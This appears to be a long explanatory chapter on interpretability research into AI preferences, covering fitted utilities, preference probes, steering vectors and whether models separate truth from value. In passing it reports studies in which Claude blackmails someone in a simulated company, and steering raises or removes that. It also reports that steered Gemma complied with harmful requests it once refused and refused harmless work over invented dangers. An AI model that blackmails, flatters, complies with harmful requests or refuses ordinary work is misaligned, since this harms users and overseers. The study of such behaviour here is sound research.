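The correlation between a model's stated values and its ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and even 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Part of the gap may come from beliefs, since someone devoted to their family could still think their parents would get better care in a facility. The models were also fairly small or old by current standards, and the larger ones gave steadier answers. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire as a record of what motivates a model.

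### Fitting utilities to choices

Researchers can get more detailed information by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over another.

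They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible.

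Suppose the café assistant has to rank three outcomes: the owner gets an accurate verdict, a compliment or no reply. Suppose also that every variance is 1/2, which makes the denominator 1. The assistant chooses the accurate verdict over the compliment 69% of the time, and the compliment over no reply 84% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is about 0.69 and Φ(1) is about 0.84, the three utilities could be 1.5, 1 and 0. These utilities predict that the assistant will choose the accurate verdict over no reply 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.93. If it usually chose no reply instead, its preferences would be circular and no set of utilities would fit them.

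Larger models' choices fitted this picture better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations, and in larger models these predicted utilities matched the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

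The fitted numbers reflect credences as well as desires, because the expected utility of an uncertain outcome depends on both. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for uncertain outcomes are close to the expected utilities, even when the probabilities aren't stated. For example, the models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of their utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. If a model's forecast of who the candidate would be changed, its utility for a Democratic win would change even though its aims stayed the same. A probe trained on these utilities therefore partly measures the model's forecasts.

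### How the question shapes the answer

Critics doubt that these choices reveal stable preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey.

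Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model say it was indifferent. This is a serious objection, because a model that doesn't care about either outcome still has to pick one in a forced choice. If it breaks ties in a regular way, for example by favouring whichever country is mentioned more often in charity appeals, a set of utilities will fit its choices well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the outcomes matter to the model.

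Later work has also found that a model's measured preferences depend on how it is asked. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt could bring out or suppress a model's preferences among things like cities, names and numbers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in two languages. Switching to English changed the probability of a given choice by about 20 percentage points on average and reversed two to six of each model's choices. But the two Anthropic models compared most closely ranked in the same order in both languages, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the figures for any one model.

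A single ranking may also not describe a model's preferences well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controls for the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question, and still finds that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. A probe trained on a single set of utilities might therefore capture an average of rankings that the model never uses together.

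### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

Fitted utilities rank outcomes, but a desire also moves a system to bring outcomes about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities also reflect what motivates a model. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

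Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better when asked. Entries written with an added plea for extra effort won 77% of the time, and entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61%.

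The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They evidently didn't ignore the prize, because they did worse work when it would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40% of the time against entries with no sponsor. But training them to avoid helping with harm could have this effect whether or not they believed the money was real. A model might also aim to do each job well whoever benefits, in which case it could have real preferences about the outcomes that don't affect how well it writes. Even so, the fact that a utility predicts a model's questionnaire choices well is clearly not enough to show that it is a desire.

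### The preference vector

Choices between tasks are closer to action, because the model then does the task it chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Oscar Gilg and colleagues used such choices to train a probe for what a model favours. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, let it choose one to complete, and fitted a utility for each task from the choices.

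The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B one task at a time and recorded each model's residual stream near the end of the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to fit a linear probe that predicts a task's utility, and another 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

On the last 1,000 tasks, the correlation between the probe's predicted utilities and the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On a topic the probe hadn't seen in training, such as mathematics or fiction, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

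A probe could predict well just by recognising harmful requests or sums, without detecting any preference. To check, the researchers trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate network that summarises the content of a text. For both models, probes on the model's own activations predicted better than the encoder's probe, especially on new topics. This makes an explanation based only on content less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training the encoder's probe on utilities may also have taught it something about which tasks models like.

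Better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. When the prompt told the model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. The scores also tracked the model's preferences in harder cases, such as when a model told to love cheese and find mathematics tedious was given a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character an interest in a subject or a dislike of it. The probe's score usually rose most for the one task, out of 50, that matched the interest.

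These tests resemble the devaluation experiments with rats. If a model only had a stored score for "mathematics problem", that score should not change when the problem mentions cheese. Gemma and Qwen seem to combine what a task involves with what the prompt says they like. But the prompt supplied the new preference, so the tests don't show how a preference from training would behave.

The most striking change came with an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote replies as if Gemma had complied. For the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones on average. For Damien Kross, it scored them 1.15 points higher. With the text encoder's probe, the difference also changed, from −3.23 to −1.01, but the harmless versions still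 scored higher.

The probe was much worse at predicting Damien Kross's choices between individual tasks. His utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that read only the assistant's preferences should have done slightly worse than chance. But its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with his utilities. This suggests that the two characters partly share a representation of preference, though a probe trained on Kross's own choices did considerably better.

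### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 150 pairs of tasks. In layer 23, they added the vector to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. At the greatest strength they report, 6% of the average length of an activation vector, Gemma chose the favoured task with a probability of about 0.99. When they reversed the signs, the probability fell to about 0.01. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing these results, so the figures of 0.99 and 0.01 probably overstate the effect a little, but it is still very large.

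Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, making one less attractive worked much better than making it more attractive, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly.

The vector seems to change preferences rather than increase obedience to the persona's instructions. If it increased obedience, steering Damien Kross should always push him towards cruelty, but he chose a helpful task when the researchers steered towards it. The vector did make him more evil in open conversation, where no task was the target. The same steering changed the default assistant's attitude without making it evil. With negative steering, the assistant refused harmless requests because of invented dangers. With positive steering, it turned down some work as beneath it, yet complied with 65% of harmful requests that it had always refused before.

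Gemma seems to store its decision separately from the values of the tasks. Steering works best in layers 17 to 26, at the words that describe each task. In layers 28 to 34, the token that ends the user's message appears to hold the choice. When the researchers replaced the activation at that token with one from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order, Gemma's choice changed more than half the time. About 31% of choices still changed when the replacement came from a prompt with unrelated tasks, so the activation must partly encode something like "pick the first one". A probe trained at that token while a model is choosing could therefore detect the decision instead of the preference behind it. The preference vector avoids this problem because the researchers trained it on single tasks.

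### Limits of the preference vector

The steering result has not carried over to the larger model, Qwen. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, steering changed Qwen's probability of choosing a task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, even though the Qwen probe predicted utilities better. Much stronger steering didn't help. Qwen processes each token with only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer at a single layer. The probe may also be detecting a by-product of the model's preferences, which would let it predict choices well without being useful for steering.

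The vector may not work for a character that comes from training instead of a prompt. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the default assistant's probe had almost no correlation with the sadist's utilities (−0.10), and the sadist's probe had almost none with the assistant's (0.05). But in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to play eleven characters, the assistant's probe predicted every character's preferences better than their similarity to the assistant's would suggest. The experiments differed in the model, the characters and the training, so it is hard to know which case a dangerous model would resemble.

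The direction is also not unique. After removing it from Gemma's activations, the researchers could train a new probe that predicted preferences almost as well on familiar topics, though it did badly on new ones. Removing the direction while Gemma was choosing left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more of them. Gemma responds strongly to the direction but seems to have other ways of reaching the same choice.

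The vector also may not represent only preference, because the same probe scores true statements higher than false ones. And a task's utility may depend on how well the model expects to do it. A model that chose sums over poems might enjoy sums, in the functional sense, or might expect to write a poor poem.

### A value function is a forecast about a goal

Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity that combines expectations and goals in this way. The value function gives the future reward that an agent can expect from a state s:

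V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the café assistant would get a single reward of 10 for pleasing the owner, and expects praise to work 60% of the time. Ignoring any delay, the value of praising the plan is 6. That number would change with new evidence about the owner's tastes or with a change in what the assistant wants. A value function therefore combines belief and desire, and a researcher who finds one has to measure something else to separate the two.

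In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in the small language model Qwen3-8B. They define value as the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goals. Value in this sense is closer to a belief than value in the standard sense, because it leaves out how much the goals are worth, but what counts as success still depends on those goals.

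The researchers built the axis from 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player discovers the rule, they know that a dash in the next paragraph will earn a point, so their prospects should improve as soon as it appears. The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the words after the dash, subtracted the average over the words before it, and averaged these differences across conversations. The direction this produced distinguished "before" from "after" with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 new rules.

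They then tried the axis on 455 competition mathematics questions. After Qwen solved each one, they asked if it thought its answer was correct. Activations were further along the axis for the reply "yes" than for "no", and this reversed when they asked if the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just detect agreement. Readings also fell just before Qwen wrote phrases like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering towards high value made Qwen change course less often and express more confidence, while steering towards low value did the opposite.

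The results on code are harder to interpret. On 225 programming problems, readings were generally higher for correct solutions than for buggy versions. But replacing variable names with single letters, which makes a program harder to read without making it wrong, lowered the readings more than ordinary bugs did. The axis may partly track whether code looks like good work, as well as whether it will succeed.

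### Training a taste for a word

Jiang and colleagues also gave Qwen new preferences. They trained 50 copies to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from short lists by rewarding that choice over the others. The copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The axis gave that word the highest reading in the model's reply on 36% of lists, up from 21%, although nothing in the training referred to the axis.

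The trained preference for a word also affected unrelated work, apparently by making the models more confident about code. When the researchers asked the trained copies to use their favourite word in variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as Qwen did when steered towards high value. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it.

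But the axis does not seem to represent how desirable an option is. When the researchers steered a word in the user's list towards high value, the original model did not pick it more often. It picked the word about 38% of the time without steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. Training also barely changed the axis's readings for favourite words in the user's list, though it raised the readings for those words in the model's own reply.

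A second direction behaved more like a preference. The researchers built this "boundary" axis by comparing paragraphs from before and after the player's first +1. Steering a word along it raised the model's chance of choosing that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. The effect is small compared with the preference vector's on Gemma, and the researchers tested only ten words. Still, the result suggests that a model can represent how good an option is separately from how well its own work is going.

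The value axis would be hard to use on the café assistant for the same reason a value function would be. A high reading while the assistant praised the plan might mean that it expected its verdict to be accurate, or that it expected the owner to be pleased. Readings from real conversations with Qwen are similarly ambiguous. Among the prompts with the lowest readings were "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Qwen may expect to answer these badly, or its training may have discouraged some answers. Politically sensitive questions did not show a pattern of low readings before Qwen was trained as an assistant.

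### Emotion concepts

Emotions usually combine beliefs and desires too. A desperate person wants something badly and thinks the chances of getting it are running out. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Nicholas Sofroniew, reported in 2026 that they found representations of 171 emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representations followed the emotional tone of a conversation and helped predict sycophancy, blackmail and cheating on tasks. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reviews this work.

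They also affected behaviour. In a simulated company where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail someone, it did so 22% of the time without steering. Strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. This doesn't show that steering changed what Claude wanted. More desperation might have made the goal seem more important, or made honest ways of reaching it seem hopeless. It might also have made Claude write like a desperate character.

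Goldenberg and Gross think that Anthropic found concepts of emotions, not emotions. They see no sign in Claude of the broad changes that fear causes in people, such as narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and preparing the body to act. They also point out that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent "fear" direction looks more like knowledge of what fear is. Researchers could partly test the first point by checking whether "fear" narrows Claude's attention, since activations affect what a model attends to. But for finding out what a model wants, whether the state is about Claude's own situation matters more than whether it counts as an emotion, because a model also needs a representation of desperation to write about a desperate character or to recognise that the café's owner is desperate.

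## Whether truth and value share a direction

A model might represent "this is true" and "this is good" along the same direction in its activations. If so, a reading along that direction could not separate what the model believes from what it favours. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that language models have such a direction.

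### The Valence-Assent Axis

Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. They showed it 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to answer A for support or B for oppose. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. For this step they used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half.

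They focused on layer 28, where the two versions of the task gave the most similar directions. The first principal component there accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and its readings had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's stance. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

Lu and colleagues derived two more axes in the same way. For an axis of valence, or how good or bad something is, the model classified single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For a truth axis, it judged whether statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong. Readings on the original axis correlated at 0.964 with readings on the valence axis and at 0.995 with readings on the truth axis. When the truth axis was derived from simple sums instead, the correlation was 0.988. They therefore named the original axis the Valence-Assent Axis,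 where assent is agreement that a claim is true.

Steering along the axis changed the model's answers in other tasks. It made the model more or less likely to call a news headline positive, and to pick "correct" over "incorrect" when the prompt offered only those two words. It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

Steering could also make the model argue for false answers. When the researchers asked whether toads are frogs, steering towards "no" made the model dwell on the differences between the two animals, while steering towards "yes" made it explain how toads are classified. The researchers call an argument a "coherent hallucination" if it supports its conclusion but contains false claims. Such arguments became more common as they steered harder against the truth in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

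The axis also affected longer arguments about debatable statements. As steering went from negative to positive, the 14-billion-parameter model moved from opposing the statements to supporting them. The share of its arguments that were sound fell from about 67% at the strongest negative setting to 37% at the strongest positive one. The choice of statements may explain some of this drop, since some are hard to support with sound arguments, such as the claims that the Earth is flat and that lucky numbers bring wealth.

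### Similar readings from different directions

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare readings, and even perpendicular probes can give nearly the same readings, as Ying and colleagues pointed out. The same thing can happen when activations form two clusters. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. The first is around 5 when the model is about to give a favourable answer and around −5 otherwise, and all three include random noise with a variance of 1. The axes (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are 60 degrees apart. If both kinds of answer are equally common, the first number has a variance of 25 + 1 = 26, and the correlation between readings on the two axes is

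26 / (26 + 1) ≈ 0.963.

This is almost exactly the correlation reported for valence. The gap between the clusters is so large that it hides most other differences, so any two axes that separate the same clusters well will give highly correlated readings.

Lu and colleagues also compared the directions. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the original axis had a similarity of 0.556 to the valence axis (an angle of roughly 56 degrees) and 0.640 to the truth axis (roughly 50 degrees). Across the eight models, the similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for valence and from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth. This is a lot of overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But each axis also seems to have a large component of its own.

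Computing the correlation within a single cluster would be a better test of whether the two axes measure the same thing. In the three-number example, if we include only the favourable answers, the first number's variance falls to 1 and the correlation falls to 1/2. If goodness and truth were one quantity inside the model, readings on the two axes should still rise and fall together among the statements it endorses. The reported correlations combine both clusters, so they can't show whether this happens.

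Even truth alone may need more than one direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one direction for "is true" and another for "is false" in 16 models. Exact opposites would span one dimension, but with the method that generalised better, the two directions spanned an effective 1.93 dimensions, close to the maximum of two. A model may need both because it represents some statements as neither true nor false.

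### Goodness, truth or agreement

The shared component may be the model's verdict. All three tasks asked the model to judge something, and the researchers recorded its activations just before it answered, so the biggest difference between those activations was probably whether the coming answer was favourable. Even the value task may have measured agreement more than liking, because supporting "Abortion should be a legal option" means agreeing with a claim about what the law should be.

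The list of "valenced" words has a similar problem. A quarter of the pairs were about truth or reliability, including "true" and "false", and another pair was "support" and "oppose", so some of the overlap between valence and assent was already in the word list. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) raises a related objection to recent claims that models have states resembling pleasure and pain. He argues that the experiments do not adequately distinguish such states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Similarly, a model can classify "cruel" as a negative word without favouring or opposing anything.

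Lu and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the axis encodes one particular word. They had the model answer with different letters, words and numbers, and varied the order of the options in the word-choice task. But "A" always meant support, a high number was always favourable, and no prompt required a "yes" to reject a statement, as "Is this statement incorrect?" would. Their methods also don't include steering along random directions for comparison.

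One of the paper's supplementary tests helps to separate truth from agreement. It compared how well readings in the alphabet task predicted the correct answer and the answer the model gave. In seven of the eight models, the readings predicted the model's own answers better. For example, Gemma 2 9B got only 51% of the questions right. Its readings separated its own "right" and "wrong" answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but separated true from false statements with an AUROC of only 0.71. The axis could therefore track either a mistaken belief or a verdict.

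Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, was the exception. It got 78% of the questions right, but its readings separated true from false statements almost perfectly (0.999) and predicted its answers less well (0.938). An internal record that stays correct when the model answers wrongly is more like a belief than a decision about what to say. Testing other large models on harder questions would help show whether they share this pattern.

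The reasoning of steered models also suggests that the axis can change a verdict without changing the belief behind it. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered that "ice" does not come before "house" in alphabetical order. Under moderate steering, it wrote that "h" comes before "i", so "house" should come first, but then concluded that "ice" comes first. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent. They predict that it should have little effect on a question such as "3 + 8 = ?", where the model has nothing to accept or reject.

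*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports more direct evidence of shared machinery for verdicts. The researchers studied attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, in 14 open models. They used 227 pairs of phrases, each with a better and a worse version, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs involved morality, others prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and the rest involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. The researchers copied each head's output on one version into the model's processing of the other and measured how far the model's verdict moved.

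The heads that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other standards. Their share of the total effect was the same for both groups when the prompt included the word "morally", and the ratio was 0.90 without it. Removing these heads' output reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whether or not the pair was moral. Adding a single direction also shifted every kind of judgement.

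But the models still kept track of which standard applied. When Liga and colleagues gave them a phrase and asked what it was "a matter of", their preferred answer matched the human annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time. So a model may assess different things separately and then pass the results to shared machinery for approving or disapproving. Beliefs and desires could both feed into that machinery, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because judging whether a conclusion is justified is different from judging whether it is true.

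Other work suggests that models distinguish kinds of agreement before they answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The two agreement directions were nearly identical in early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but their similarity fell below 0.2 in the middle layers. The praise direction was almost perpendicular to both throughout. If one axis contained everything a model represents about truth and approval, the two agreement directions should have stayed similar, although low similarity doesn't prove that the representations are independent.

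### A preference probe that detects truth

Some evidence for a link between truth and value comes from a probe trained on neither truth nor agreement. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* derived a preference vector from models' choices between tasks, then tested it on 500 true and 500 false statements that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B had each judged correctly three times out of three. The researchers either asked the model to say the statement or presented it as an answer the model had already given.

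The probe scored true statements higher than false ones on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If true and false statements' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the probe would rank a random true statement above a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

One explanation is that these models have a functional preference for truth. Developers train assistants to be honest, so an assistant might prefer to avoid tasks that require it to say something false. The probe could then be detecting this preference, while a separate representation stores whether the statement is true.

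The probe might instead detect a general sense that an answer is right. The value axis that Jiang and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model seems to track something like this, since its readings rise when the model represents its work as likely to succeed. Or training may have linked truth and value by rewarding accurate answers along with helpful and harmless ones. A model trained this way could represent true statements much as it represents other things it was rewarded for, without separately aiming to be truthful.

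The probe's training tasks suggest a more mundane explanation. Gemma's least favourite tasks included finding supplements that a seller could "falsely claim" reverse ageing and using deepfake videos of satisfied customers. A probe trained on such examples could learn that signs of falsehood predict low utility, even if the model dislikes those tasks only because they are harmful.

The text encoder's results also weaken the case that the model likes truth. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder using the same utilities, and it separated true from false statements about as well as the preference vector did. The encoder doesn't choose between tasks, so at least part of the link between truth and preference may come from how people write about true and false things. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports a related pattern in models' own writing.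 Models responded to true headlines with more positive emotion than to false ones, even when nobody had told them which were true. But false headlines may also tend to describe nastier events.

When the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar and that accuracy disgusted it, the difference between the probe's scores for true and false statements went from 1.9 standard deviations to −1.84. The changes were smaller in Qwen. Gemma's result shows that the probe can't be reading a fixed record of the facts. The reversal could reflect a liking for truth, which the liar lacks, or a sense of the right answer, which for a liar is a falsehood. The factuality probes that reversed on "opposite day" left a similar ambiguity. Here the encoder's probe also reversed when the prompt demanded lies, so the prompt's wording alone may cause the effect.

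### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Models can also confuse different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One set runs from "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." Moral and grammatical quality vary independently across the 68 sentences, so accurate ratings of the two should be almost uncorrelated. For human raters, the correlation was 0.05.

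Several open models showed much higher correlations: 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5 7B gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The influence went only one way, since grammar had almost no effect on these models' moral ratings.

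The closed models and some of the open ones showed no significant sign of this mistake. For example, Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings correlated at only 0.04 with human moral ratings. The number of parameters didn't predict the effect, but models from the same family tended to behave alike, so the effect may depend on how developers train them.

In a second set of 68 sentences, the researchers kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object with a known price. For example, the narrator who donates a kidney notices either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. Ratings of economic value should have depended only on the price of the watch, but they also rose with the morality of the action. The correlation between economic and moral ratings was 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model.

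The result for prices is harder to interpret than the one for grammar. Cho and colleagues asked models to rate the economic value of each sentence, and a donated kidney is arguably worth more than any of the watches. They also compared the ratings with retail prices rather than with ratings from people who had read the same instructions. The grammar task is less ambiguous. Immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, but that is unlikely to explain the grammar result, because the correlation was still 0.40 when the researchers matched sentences on how predictable they were to Qwen2.5 7B.

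The researchers found a morality direction by subtracting the average activations for immoral actions from those for moral ones, and they found directions for grammar and price in a similar way. Readings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.75 at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. Morality and price correlated at 0.37 at an early layer but −0.80 at a middle one, so the relationship between two kinds of value can reverse within a single model. Models also showed these correlations before they were trained as assistants, so ordinary text may be enough to produce them, perhaps because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains.

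In Qwen2.5 7B, removing moral information by intervening on the morality direction raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also improved at some middle layers, while ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the economic and grammar ratings.

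The researchers reversed the moral component of each activation because ordinary ablation, which only removes it, had not worked reliably. They changed each activation h to h − 2(h · u)u, where u is the morality direction. If a grammar rating were g + m/2, where g is the grammatical quality and m the moral quality, a complete reversal would give g − m/2, which is just as distorted. The improvement from reversal makes more sense if the direction contained only about half of the moral signal, because the reversed half would then cancel the rest.

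These experiments cover kinds of value and factual judgements of price and grammar. They do not measure what the models want, but the café assistant could make a similar mistake. If the owner planned to donate the profits to a hospital, the assistant might overestimate them, and its praise would be sincere.

### Crossing truth, welcomeness and wording

To find out what an axis represents, researchers need prompts that independently vary whether a statement is true, whether the model would welcome it, and whether the right answer is "yes". Suppose a prompt contains a café's accounts and the statement "The café made a profit in May." The accounts show a profit in half the prompts and a loss in the rest. The model plays either a part-owner who hopes the café is doing well or a landlord who hopes it will fail and vacate the building. The question is either "Is the statement correct?" or "Is the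 statement incorrect?" An axis that tracks truth would divide the eight combinations differently from one that tracks what the model would welcome or one that tracks the answer "yes".

| Statement | Question | Honest answer | If the axis tracks truth | If it tracks welcomeness | If it tracks a coming "yes" | If it combines truth and welcomeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, welcome | Correct? | Yes | High | High | High | High |
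| True, welcome | Incorrect? | No | High | High | Low | High |
| True, unwelcome | Correct? | Yes | High | Low | High | Middle |
| True, unwelcome | Incorrect? | No | High | Low | Low | Middle |
| False, welcome | Correct? | No | Low | High | Low | Middle |
| False, welcome | Incorrect? | Yes | Low | High | High | Middle |
| False, unwelcome | Correct? | No | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| False, unwelcome | Incorrect? | Yes | Low | Low | High | Low |

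Researchers could then fit

reading = k + aT + bW + cY,

where T is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, W does the same for welcome and unwelcome statements, and Y for an honest "yes" and "no". The constant k is the average reading. Because the eight cells are balanced, a is simply half the difference between the average readings for true and false statements, and b and c work the same way.

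Suppose k and b are 0, a is 2 and c is 1. When the question is "Is the statement correct?", true statements have a reading of 3 and false ones −3. When it is "Is the statement incorrect?", true statements have a reading of 1 and false ones −1. An experimenter who asked only the first question would see a gap of 6 and might attribute all of it to truth, although a third of it comes from whether the model is about to answer "yes".

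A model can have one direction that mixes truth and welcomeness and also store the two separately, so finding a mixed direction would not prove that the model lacks separate records. To test for them, the researchers should train one probe on truth and another on welcomeness, using all the cells, and try each on the other's labels. If the records are separate, each probe should have an AUROC near 0.5 on the other's labels. If the model has only one record, no choice of training examples will produce two such probes.

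The eight cells still don't separate belief from agreement, since an honest model endorses a statement exactly when it believes it. To separate them, the researchers could repeat the experiment with instructions to lie. They could also put the question after the statement and read the activations at the statement's full stop. The text up to that point doesn't determine whether "yes" will mean accepting or rejecting the statement, though the model might already be preparing to accept or reject it.

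No published study seems to have run the whole design, but several have run parts of it. When Jiang and colleagues changed "correct" to "incorrect" in their question, the value axis's readings reversed, and so did the effect of steering on how often Qwen said "yes". But the model was also trying to produce a correct solution, so the experiment didn't separate truth from welcomeness.

Other experiments have varied truth and wording but not how welcome a statement is. At layer 7, where the probes of Poulis and colleagues failed on negated statements, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a general truth direction explained only about 10%. An experiment that varied truth and welcomeness independently could therefore give different results at different layers.

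Wording can also mislead researchers who study only behaviour. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied groups of language models that exchange messages about a claim. When the true position was also the one that affirmed the claim, the groups could appear to converge on the truth. When the researchers reversed the wording, one model's groups drifted towards the affirming side even though it was false.

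The liar experiment with the preference vector comes closest to varying truth and welcomeness independently, because it made false statements welcome. But it also changed which answer the prompt called for. Giving the model a stake in the café while still asking for an honest answer would avoid that problem.

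## Steering: changing the belief or changing the aim

A probe can show what information a model carries, but researchers have to change that information to find out how the model uses it. If the café assistant has one state for its forecast and another for its wish to please, researchers should be able to alter either one and predict which answers will change.

To build a steering vector, researchers usually collect activations from prompts that have some property and from matching prompts that lack it, then subtract the averages:

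v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it).

Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the steering strength and a negative α reverses the direction. The procedure is the same whether v represents a belief, an aim or just a tendency to use certain words, so researchers have to tell these apart by the pattern of changes that steering produces.

### What each change should do

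Suppose an honest assistant gives the café a 0.3 chance of success and tells the owner so. Researchers have three steering vectors. One raises the assistant's belief in success to 0.6, another gives it a strong wish to please the owner, and the third only makes it more likely to say "yes".

| | No steering | Belief raised | Wish to please the owner | More "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success in its private notes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
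| Chance of success it tells the owner | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "Will you bet on success at even money?" (the owner never finds out) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
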